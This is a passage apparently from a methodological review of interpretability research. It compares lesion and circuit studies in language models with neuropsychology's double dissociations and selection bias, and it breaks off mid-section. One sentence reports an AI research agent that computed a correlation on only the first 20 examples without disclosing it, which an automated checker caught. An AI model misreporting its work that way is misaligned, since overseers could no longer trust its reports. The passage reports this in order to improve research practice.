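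P(DD | T₂) = 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.0255

The likelihood ratio is therefore 25.5. If scans show that the lesions are in different places, the probability rises to 0.0505 and the ratio to 50.5. This extra support depends on the mechanisms being in the same places in both patients. Two lesions in one language model avoid that complication because both are made in the same set of weights.

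Chater (2003) is more sceptical in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. It would be a mistake to conclude that people digest the two foods with separate systems, because nearly all of the process is the same.

Another of Chater's examples concerns picking fruit and writing on a blackboard, which people normally do standing up and with the same hand. Someone who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures their legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the same parts of the body, and the double dissociation arises only because each task has a different back-up.

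This second example is particularly relevant to language models because later layers often compensate for an ablated head. Two groups of heads could contribute equally to both tasks and still show a double dissociation if the model can compensate for losing the first group only on task A and for losing the second only on task B. Holding the compensating components at their original values, as Gupta and colleagues did, would test this explanation.

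Davies and Chater disagree less than it may seem. Chater accepts that patient data can be important, and that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if whole classes of theory can't explain it. Both want researchers to compare rival explanations case by case. But Chater's examples show that a double dissociation provides little evidence about how much two tasks have in common. A theory on which the tasks share everything except one small component each may predict it just as well as a theory on which they share nothing.

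### Damaging attention and MLP blocks

In 2026 several teams damaged language models and compared the results with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) made 2,528 lesions in five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed 25% to 100% of the weights in one matrix, in either the attention heads or the MLP block of a single layer. The damaged models responded to 20 prompts, and another language model checked the responses for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning or missing function words.

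Lesions to MLP blocks caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses, compared with 56.8% for attention. MLP lesions made responses vaguer and more likely to drift off topic, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. But the overall distance between the two symptom profiles was only 3.7 percentage points, or 8.1 points when the lesions removed a whole matrix.

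These results are evidence that attention and MLP blocks differ on average in what they do, but they don't show that a model handles meaning in one and fluency in the other. As in Plaut's network, both parts could contribute to both abilities in slightly different proportions.

A single lesion could easily have given a misleading result. Roll and colleagues found that the difference between attention and MLP damage had the same direction in 77 of 97 combinations of model and prompt. A researcher with one model and one prompt would therefore have had about a one-in-five chance of getting the opposite result, even after averaging over many lesions. In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging any single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so one lesion would have made the layer appear to do nothing.

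The comparison with patients is also a reason not to give these lesions clinical names. Human specialists annotated a set of texts in which 50 of the 306 samples from people fitted a classical aphasia syndrome and none of the 255 from models did.

### Searching for a particular deficit

People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting, broken sentences, whereas people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for lesions in language models that produce each type. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the types from transcripts of patients. They then asked a model to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and ranked its attention heads by how much ablating each one made the answer resemble the target type. They ablated heads in that order until the classifier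 gave the target type a probability above 50%, then restored any heads that did not need to be ablated.

The search covered 11 models, two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type). It succeeded in 54 of the 66 combinations. In 13 cases it found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same model and task. Such a pair looks like a double dissociation between grammar and meaning.

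But the two lesions in a pair typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller one, and heads that made an answer more Broca-like usually made it more Wernicke-like as well. The Broca-like and Wernicke-like lesions also produced their intended type of deficit in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used. They still damaged the models, which typically got 4 of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 before.

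A team that tested one of these lesions only on Cinderella might have thought it had found a circuit for grammar. The search kept whichever combination of heads changed the classifier's output on one answer, so that change is weak evidence about what the heads normally do.

The same researchers got a more robust result by steering the models instead of damaging them. They measured a model's average activity on transcripts from one type of patient, subtracted its average activity on transcripts from healthy people, and added the difference to the model's activity while it generated answers. Two experts then labelled the answers to six new prompts. The table gives the number of answers that at least one expert assigned to each type.

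| | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
|---|---|---|
| Steered towards Broca's | 44 of 76 | 9 of 76 |
| Steered towards Wernicke's | 13 of 77 | 44 of 77 |

This crossover holds on prompts the researchers did not use to choose the intervention, so it is much better evidence that the model distinguishes the two types. But the two steering directions were very similar, with a median cosine similarity between 0.79 and 0.90 in every model and task (1 means identical directions). This fits Chater's account, in which two tasks share most of a system and differ in a small part of it. The crossover also concerns how a model represents two styles of impaired speech, which may differ from how it produces grammar and meaning in ordinary text.

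### Predicting a dissociation from a missing part

In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can name pictures but has no component for encoding speech sounds. If people retrieve a word and encode its sounds in separate stages, the damaged model should make errors of meaning on the same pictures as patients do, but sound-related errors on different pictures.

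The researchers had data from 88 patients who had named 175 pictures. They added random noise to the model's weights, one layer at a time, and collected about 37 million naming attempts. For each type of response, they calculated the rank correlation across pictures between how often the model gave it and how often the patients did.

| Response | Example or description | Predicted to match patients? | Correlation |
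|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "cat" for a cat | Yes | 0.50 |
| Unrelated | a word with no link to the target | Yes | 0.44 |
| Mixed | "rat" for "cat" | Yes | 0.41 |
| Semantic | "dog" for "cat" | Yes | 0.32 |
| No response | | Unclear | 0.42 |
| Nonword | an invented word that sounds like the target | Unclear | 0.35 |
| Formal | "mat" for "cat" | No | 0.11 |
| Neologism | an invented word unlike the target | No | 0.08 |

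Six of the eight correlations were statistically significant, and the last two were not. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two stages of word production are separable. The results supported their predictions, and rarity doesn't explain the result, because formal errors were more than twice as common as semantic ones.

However, as with a patient's test scores, the difference itself needs testing. Assuming the correlations are independent, the gap between semantic and formal errors is about two standard errors on the rank correlations, which is borderline, and about 1.7 on the Pearson correlations, which Yang and colleagues also report. The gap between correct responses and formal errors is much clearer, at about four standard errors on the rank correlations.

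The dissociation also goes in only one direction. Nobody has shown a model that matches patients on errors of sound but not on errors of meaning, so errors of sound may just be harder for any model to match.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 sets of random noise and got almost identical results each time. But each repetition covered 4,000 combinations of layer and damage, so their agreement doesn't show that a single lesion would have been enough. For noise in layer 19 alone, the correlation for formal errors was 0.27, close to the overall figure for semantic errors. A researcher who damaged only that layer could have concluded that the model matches patients on errors of sound. Yang and colleagues also damaged four smaller models, but compared them with patients only on correct responses, so the evidence for the dissociation comes from one model.

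## How the choice of example changes its weight

Neuropsychologists rarely pick the patients they write about at random. They are much more likely to write a case report about someone who can no longer read but still recognises every face than about someone who has become slightly worse at both. For *Category-selective deficits are the exception and not the rule*, Rice, Kerry and colleagues (2021) instead chose patients by the location of their brain damage, whatever symptoms it had caused. They recruited 64 people who had each had a single stroke in the territory of the posterior cerebral artery, which supplies the back of the brain.

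### Choosing patients by their lesions

Research on this part of the brain had relied heavily on two rare disorders. People with pure alexia lose the ability to read but can still recognise objects and faces. People with pure prosopagnosia can't recognise faces but read normally. Textbooks present this double dissociation as evidence that people recognise words and faces largely independently.

Rice and colleagues gave their patients closely matched tests of words, objects and faces, and compared each patient with 46 healthy people.

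| Deficit | Patients |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Words, objects and faces | 22 |
| Two of the three | 15 |
| Words only | 6 |
| Objects only | 0 |
| Faces only | 0 |

Two thirds of the patients had either no deficit or a deficit in everything, and fewer than one in ten had a deficit in just one category.

Researchers who recruit by symptom would have seen a very different group. They never meet people whose strokes caused no noticeable problem, and they turn away those with broad problems. They also tend to test the lost ability more thoroughly than the preserved one. For example, *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* (Robotham and Starrfelt, 2017) describes a patient who lost the ability to read after epilepsy surgery. The examiners measured reading in several sensitive ways, but they tested face recognition with a fairly crude 25-item test and recorded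 only accuracy, so they could easily have missed a mild problem with faces.

The same review shows how much it matters how patients are recruited. In one study, researchers tested the reading of five people chosen because they had prosopagnosia, and four performed normally on all seven tests. *Visual Agnosia and Posterior Cerebral Artery Infarcts* describes 31 patients chosen by the location of their strokes. Twenty had at least one abnormal score, but only one, who had a problem with houses, had a selective deficit by a strict statistical test.

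### What the 64 patients do not refute

Selective deficits do still occur. Five of the six patients with a word-only deficit also met the criteria for classical dissociations from both faces and objects. Other researchers have found convincing face-only deficits, usually after injuries other than strokes. *Progress in perceptual research*, a review of prosopagnosia, concludes that a complete explanation must cover both the frequent associations and the occasional dissociations. Rice and colleagues agree, and don't want neuropsychologists to give up single-case studies.

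The series also does not show that words, objects and faces share one mechanism. Patients with no deficits tended to have small lesions, and patients with all three tended to have large ones. Large lesions would produce this pattern even if the three mechanisms were separate but close together in the brain. Although Rice and colleagues describe associations as the rule, 34 of the 43 patients with any deficit were significantly worse in one category than in another. Dissociations therefore look rare only if one ability must be intact, rather than just less impaired than another.

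The absence of face-only deficits is also weaker evidence than it seems. Healthy people read single words so quickly and consistently that even slight slowing counts as a deficit, but their scores on faces vary much more. The lateral fusiform gyrus, which is important for faces, may lie on the border between the territories of two arteries, and none of these strokes damaged it selectively. Choosing patients by artery also filters the sample, though not by the symptoms the researchers want to count.

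In *Systematic evaluation of high-level visual deficits and lesions*, a follow-up on the same patients, Robotham, Rice and colleagues (2023) looked for the regions where damage best predicted poor performance. These mostly matched what the selective cases had suggested, with words depending more on the left side of the brain and faces more on the right. So the selective cases had shown reasonably well where damage matters, even though they were unlike the typical patient.

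Researchers can also select within a case by choosing which results to emphasise. Carbon monoxide poisoning left a patient, D.F., unable to recognise everyday objects, but she could still grasp them. Many took this as evidence that the brain has one visual pathway for recognition and another for action. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Can Stumble When They Make Conclusions from Examining Single Patients* describes how Marc Himmelbach and two colleagues later gave the same tests to 20 healthy women. D.F. did substantially worse than them on the motor tasks too, so hers is at most a strong dissociation rather than a classical one. Himmelbach thinks the main problem with single-case research is that researchers report results selectively and simplify ambiguous findings.

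### From 1,000 graphs to two

Interpretability researchers apply a similar filter when they look through many attribution graphs and write up the most interesting one. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) automated this search for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A researcher can take an hour or two to label and group the features in one graph. Patel and colleagues used a language model instead, which cost about five cents per graph when they kept only the most influential features.

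The 1,000 prompts came from places in Wikipedia snippets where Gemma's top prediction was the correct next word, its probability was no higher than 80%, and the word was not something like "the" or "of". Only a few percent of the candidates met all three conditions.

A second language model then scored every graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria, including whether it contained a hidden intermediate concept, whether it showed several competing answers, and whether the mechanism was unexpected. Patel and colleagues used the scores to pick ten graphs for manual review and found two of them interesting.

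One of the two examples used the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active even though the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let the model keep writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. In the other example, the model had to name a category of Academy Award, and features for several categories were active at once.

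These numbers don't mean that Gemma plans ahead on one prompt in 1,000, because nobody reviewed the other 990 graphs and the scoring model may have missed good examples among them. The model was also instructed to give low unexpectedness scores to graphs containing exactly what a person would guess. Ordinary mechanisms were therefore unlikely to reach the final ten, just as patients with ordinary deficits are unlikely to become case reports.

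Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries, and reported the outcome of every one. In 97, the annotated graph contained a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Because they chose the prompts by their wording and not by what the graphs looked like, the result is some evidence of how common these feature groups are for questions of this form.

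### Early warnings about hand-picked examples

Concern about selected examples predates attribution graphs. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers too often assumed, without checking, that an individual example represented the phenomenon it illustrated. They warned that judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, intentional or not. They also considered existence proofs weak unless there was strong prior evidence that the phenomenon did not exist. They advised showing where an example lies in the distribution of whatever the researchers are measuring.

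*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that selected examples can be very misleading. Researchers usually interpreted a neuron in BERT, an early Google language model, by running many sentences through the model and reading the few that activated the neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

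Bolukbasi and colleagues examined 25 randomly chosen neurons and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Any one of these patterns would have made a convincing figure in a paper. The researchers also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated neurons most strongly and in 82% of the equivalent sets for random directions, compared with 14% of sets of randomly drawn sentences.

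Part of the explanation is that BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to resemble each other even if the direction has no meaning. The top ten are also an extreme selection from 164,246 Quora questions, and the neuron may respond to something quite different in the rest. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets.

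Cherry-picking has remained a problem since these papers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, points out that cherry-picked results aren't enough to show that researchers understand a neuron. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) reports that language models asked to explain an agent's wrong actions justified them in 80–95% of cases. But there were only 20 cases per model, all from an eight-day window, and the researchers acknowledge that their logs don't describe the selection process in enough detail to rule out cherry-picking.

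AI systems that do interpretability research can make the same mistake. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated checker that reruns a study's code instead of relying on the write-up. The checker found that an AI research agent had calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples without saying so, which a reader of the write-up alone would have had little chance of noticing. In another study, it found that ablating the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

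### How much is a selected success worth?

Suppose a mechanism is either common, present on 80% of prompts of some kind, or rare, present on 5%. A team publishes one prompt on which it found the mechanism.

If the team picked one prompt at random and would have reported the result either way, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1 in favour of "common". This is fairly strong evidence from a single case.

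Now suppose the team may have tried up to 20 prompts and would have published any success. Taking the full 20, the reader has learned only that at least one of them worked. If *q* is the chance of success on each prompt, and the prompts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in 20) = 1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰

The probability that a search finds at least one example of the mechanism is almost exactly 1 if the mechanism is common and 0.64 if it is rare, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The published graph and every intervention on it might be identical to those for an example chosen without a search.

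Real tools also miss mechanisms that are present. Let *p* be the prevalence and *d* the probability that the tool detects the mechanism when it is present, so *q* = *p* × *d*. If *d* is a quarter, roughly the share of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying, *q* is 0.2 for a common mechanism and 0.0125 for a rare one. The chance of at least one success in 20 is then 0.99 for the common mechanism and 0.22 for the rare one, a ratio of about 4.4 to 1.

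A published success is more informative when the tool is worse. Twenty tries with a good tool will probably turn up even a rare mechanism, so finding one is little evidence that the mechanism is common, whereas the same number of tries with a poor tool would probably have missed a rare mechanism.

The conclusion reverses if the team reports that it tried 20 prompts and exactly one worked:

P(exactly one success in 20) = 20 × *q* × (1 − *q*)¹⁹

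With the poor tool, this is 0.058 for a common mechanism and 0.197 for a rare one, which favours "rare" by about 3.4 to 1.

| What the reader knows | Tool always detects the mechanism | Tool detects it a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One random prompt, and it worked | 16 to 1 for common | 16 to 1 for common |
| At least one success in 20 tries | 1.6 to 1 for common | 4.4 to 1 for common |
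| Exactly one success in 20 tries | about 450 billion to 1 for rare | 3.4 to 1 for rare |

The ratio keeps shrinking as the search gets longer. After 1,000 tries, even the poor tool is practically certain to find a mechanism with 5% prevalence, so a single published success provides almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

These figures assume that researchers never mistakenly see the mechanism on a prompt where it is absent. If they did on 2% of such prompts, the poor tool's 16 to 1 would fall to about 6.5 to 1, and its 4.4 to 1 to about 2.1 to 1. Such mistakes seem plausible, given that the annotators found patterns in random directions in BERT.

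### Reporting the failures

A team can therefore make a worked example much more informative with little extra work by stating how many prompts it tried, how it chose them, and how many worked. Even knowing which prompt worked first helps. With the poor tool, a first success on the second prompt favours "common" by about 13 to 1, while a first success on the fifteenth slightly favours "rare".

Reporting why the other prompts failed also helps. An unreadable graph provides no evidence about the mechanism, but a readable graph that clearly shows the answer was produced another way is evidence against it. Suppose a quarter of graphs are readable whether or not the mechanism is present, and readable graphs are always right. If a team tries 20 prompts and gets 15 unreadable graphs, one that shows the mechanism, and four that show something else, the results favour "rare" by about 32 to 1. If the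 team reported only one success and 19 failures, the same results would favour "rare" by 3.4 to 1.

A reader also needs to know the rough detection rate, which can vary widely between mechanisms. Patel and colleagues checked by hand the three capital-city graphs in which their system had found no intermediate step. Two did contain suitable features, so the system had succeeded on 97 of the 99 graphs that had them. They then tried the system on about 200 addition problems, looking for the separate pathways that Lindsey and colleagues had reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups of features it produced had names describing any arithmetic mechanism. Most were named after digits or symbols in the problem.

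Gemma may add differently from Claude, but labels this coarse could not have shown the pathways in either model. The groups still scored well on automated coherence tests, so a good score doesn't mean the tool would have found the mechanism.

### When it is fine to choose

Deliberate selection can still be appropriate. To explain why a model made a particular serious mistake, researchers should study that mistake. If a theory implies that something never happens, they should look for the prompt most likely to disprove it. H.B.'s normal reading of made-up words was unusual, but it was still a counterexample.

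Selecting cases is also the only practical way to study some rare phenomena. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy*, a review of patients with parietal lobe damage, points out that studies recruiting stroke patients regardless of lesion location may include too few with damage in areas that strokes seldom affect. Collecting published cases can fill this gap. But the review warns that people who struggle with calculation are much more likely to have their cases published than people with other number problems, so the collection can't show how common each problem is.

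Exploration is another good reason to choose a particular example, provided that the confirming tests come afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run their validation experiments only after settling on their case studies. The experiments could therefore have contradicted their claims, which would not have been possible if they had chosen the cases whose interventions worked best. Testing afterwards strengthens the evidence for the claim about each prompt, but it doesn't make the prompts any more typical.

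Researchers can estimate prevalence from a deliberately uneven sample if they know each example's chance of selection. Suppose a team reviews the ten highest-scoring graphs out of 1,000, as Patel and colleagues did, and also reviews 99 drawn at random from the remaining 990. It finds planning in two of the ten and three of the 99. Each of the 99 represents ten of the remaining graphs, so the estimate is 2 + 3 × 10 = 32 graphs with planning, or 3.2% of the 1,000. The estimate would be rough because most of it comes from three graphs, but the team would still have the two striking examples to study in detail.

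## Whether the same mechanism appears on other prompts

Before researchers can count how often a mechanism occurs, they have to decide what counts as the same mechanism on two prompts. A model uses different features when it plans to end a line with "rabbit" than when it plans to end it with "green", but most people would probably call both planning. In 2026 several teams traced large numbers of prompts and compared the circuits. The circuits for prompts of the same kind seemed to share nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on how the teams compared them.

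### The circuit for indirect object identification

Much of this research uses indirect object identification (IOI), the task on which Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair. The model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 Small does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Roughly, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discounts the one that appears twice, and outputs the other. To their knowledge, nobody had reverse-engineered a natural behaviour of a language model on this scale before, though they acknowledged gaps in their explanation.

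Researchers usually find the circuit for a task by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. GPT-2 Small may therefore have more than one circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), though researchers have often referred to "the IOI circuit".

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how similar two circuits are is the Jaccard index. For circuits *A* and *B*:

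*J*(*A*, *B*) = (number of parts in both circuits) / (number of parts in at least one of them)

The Jaccard index of two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. The parts can be components, neurons, features or connections. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Intermediate values can make the overlap seem smaller than it is. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 72 of them, the index is 72/128, or 0.56. A difference in size also limits the index, so a circuit with 10 connections can't have an index above 0.36 with one that has 28. Two random selections of 10% of a model's parts would have an index of about 0.05.

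### Heads recur but neurons mostly don't

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks in five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions.

Patching every component separately on every prompt would have taken too long, so they used two fast approximations. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates the effect of patching from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component's activity changed very slightly. Relevance patching (RelP) is similar but uses different rules to trace the effect back through the model.

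A prompt's circuit consisted of the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task circuit consisted of the units that appeared in the circuits of at least half the prompts. Li and Subramani then calculated:

reuse = average over prompts of (units in both the prompt's circuit and the task circuit) / (units in the prompt's circuit)

They also checked whether each task's circuit was specific to that task. They measured how much accuracy on the task fell when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average fall when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits.

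| | Attention heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, one prompt's circuit seems to represent the others very well, but this is partly because the units are large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLP blocks, and each prompt's circuit contains 24 components. On addition prompts, nearly all of those 24 were MLP blocks. Even if the two MLP blocks left out had been picked at random for each prompt, reuse would still have been close to 100%.

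The specificity gap supports the same conclusion. On most tasks, ablating the task circuit did more harm than ablating a random set of components of the same number and type, so the circuit's components matter, but they matter about equally for the other tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A worked example that identified these components would probably replicate on almost any other prompt but reveal little about the task. Addition was an exception. Ablating only the components that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

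Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B using learned features, which are closer to the units in attribution graphs. Mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model. On IOI, ablating the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by at least 12, making the name more than 100,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the template, while the features that pick out the name differ from prompt to prompt. That seems plausible, but each prompt's own set was at least four times larger than the shared set, so some of the difference could be due to ablating more features.

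Two prompts can share few features and still use the same mechanism. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland", "California" features took the place of "Texas" features. Counting shared features would make that step look different on the two prompts, although the arrangement was the same. The reuse figures for neurons and features are therefore better read as a lower limit on how much the prompts have in common.

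### How much of the variation is noise?

Two circuits can differ because the model did something different or because the researchers' estimates were imprecise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured exact effects by patching each connection in GPT-2 Small on each prompt. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. When they used a fast approximation instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

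The variation in the exact effects is real, because the model gives the same result every time for a given prompt and patch. Suppose one connection has an average effect of 1 and another has an average effect of 0.8, each with a standard deviation of half its mean, and that the effects are independent and normally distributed. Each connection then pushes the output in its usual direction on about 98% of prompts, but the connection that is weaker on average has the larger effect on 38% of prompts. In this example, a single prompt would usually show the direction of an effect correctly but would often misrank the two connections. The approximation is less reliable even about direction. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the estimate has the wrong sign on about 16% of prompts.

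Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem, but it returns when researchers turn scores into a circuit. They keep the connections with the highest scores and drop the rest, so a tiny change in score can determine whether a connection is kept. Méloux and colleagues measured this by drawing prompts at random from the original set with replacement (bootstrapping), so some appeared several times and others not at all. They did this 100 times and looked for a circuit each time. The table gives averages over the models and tasks they tested.

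| What changed between circuits | Mean Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the same prompts | 0.56 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

They tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach 0.8 under bootstrapping before researchers call it stable.

Resampling the original prompts changed the circuits more than paraphrasing did, which is odd. But the two averages don't cover the same tasks, since Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase one of the three, so they don't show that wording matters less than sampling. Many of the circuits also matched the full model poorly, with the bootstrapped ones disagreeing with it on 44% of inputs on average. Differences among circuits that reproduce so little of a behaviour are weak evidence about how the model produces it.

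More worryingly, circuits that did better also differed from each other. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Méloux and colleagues changed two settings of the search on a task where the model has to continue a date range with a later year. One version gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. Their Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections, but each matched the full model on about 80% of inputs.

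Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task. Their EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had a mean Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. If one prompt is traced with EAP-IG and another with RelP, any difference between the circuits may therefore come mostly from the methods rather than the prompts.

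Better estimates can remove some of this noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, introduced a method called CEAP, which corrects a weakness in EAP-IG. Both methods start from a corrupted prompt, which the researchers have altered so that a different answer is correct, and move towards the original in small steps. They measure the gradient at each step but combine the results differently:

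EAP-IG score = (total change in activity) × (average gradient over all steps)

CEAP score = Σ (change in activity during a step) × (gradient at that step)

Suppose a component's activity rises by 1, all of it in the last of ten steps. If the gradient is 1 in the first nine steps and 0 in the last, the activity changed only where it made no difference. CEAP gives the component a score of 0, but EAP-IG gives it 0.9.

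Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000 and used each sample to find a circuit. They kept templates separate and tested four models on three tasks. The circuits that CEAP found from different samples overlapped at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more. So some of the variation between circuits came from the estimation method rather than the model.

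### Different templates, different circuits

Even with the better estimator, Wu and colleagues found another kind of variation when they traced 1,000 prompts one at a time, using several templates for each task. Circuits for prompts from the same template were mostly very similar, but circuits for different templates often were not. The clearest case was subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, and circuits from one group had almost nothing in common with circuits from the other.

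They also tested whether a circuit found on one prompt worked on another. The table shows the probability of the correct verb forms minus the probability of the wrong ones for two prompts whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13.

| Prompt | Full model | Own circuit | Other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

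The second prompt needs a singular verb, as in "The teachers the parent likes", but the model preferred a plural verb when it used the circuit from the first prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that this circuit drove the output in the wrong direction. That conclusion may be too strong, because their test keeps everything outside the circuit at its activity on the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which needs a plural verb. A circuit that did nothing would probably have scored below zero too. In either case, the first prompt's circuit failed to transfer to the second, even though the second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first.

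Differences like these could be hard to interpret from a list of connections alone. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, give a better idea of what changes. Their method, ACC++, identifies which signals from earlier components caused an attention head to attend where it did, using only one run of the original model and no patching. They applied it to IOI prompts with 15 wordings and both name orders, then grouped the resulting circuits by similarity.

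In GPT-2 Small, the circuits formed two clusters that matched the order of the names. One cluster contained prompts like "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", where the answer is the second name. Four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". A later head, which copies the answer to the output, used this signal to find "Kelly".

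The other cluster contained prompts like "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer here is the first name, so a signal for the second item would pick out the wrong person. The same later head copied the answer, but it used more general signals about repeated and parallel structures. The signals' labels are only suggestive because a language model wrote them, and just 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small had labels that tested better than chance.

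If the labels are roughly right, a worked example of the Jack and Kelly prompt would correctly identify a head that matters for both kinds of prompt, but its explanation of how that head finds the answer would apply to only one kind. The relevant difference between prompts can also vary by model. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording rather than by name order.

### Does a circuit transfer?

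Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested transfer more widely in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several variants of four tasks, changing things like sentence structure, the number of people mentioned, or the position of the item in question. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. They measured faithfulness, which is 1 if the circuit alone favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than having no circuit.

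Researchers compared 136 pairs of prompt variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. For the 21 pairs from the IOI task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. Another task gave the model a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asked what one of the boxes contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

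One-way transfer may occur because the mechanism for one variant includes the mechanism for the other. If so, the choice of prompt matters, and a few results suggest that more demanding prompts make better examples. In Wu and colleagues' pair, the circuit that transferred came from the prompt with the more complicated grammar, on which the model was also less sure of the answer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for subject–verb agreement. Activity copied from other templates into the simplest one controlled the verb, but activity copied from the simplest template into the others did not. These results are too few to establish a general rule, but the idea is easy to test.

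That study also shows that a circuit can be fairly robust to changes in the prompt. Its circuit was sufficient for 81–88% of the behaviour under most changes to the original template, compared with 83% on the template itself. The exception was adding an adverb just before the verb, which someone who tried a few other changes could easily have missed.

Rai and colleagues also show why tracing many prompts together does not fully solve the problem. They mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, about as good as or better than that of a separate circuit for each task. But the mixed circuit mostly combined parts of the two separate ones, and the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. Caramazza saw the same problem in averaging over patients, and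 a high faithfulness score did not reveal it here.

### When different circuits do the same thing

A difference between circuits does not always count against a worked example, because circuits can differ while the computation stays the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found many such differences in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, later sees the beginning of it again, and has to supply the next word. They kept the task the same but varied how common the words were in the model's training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

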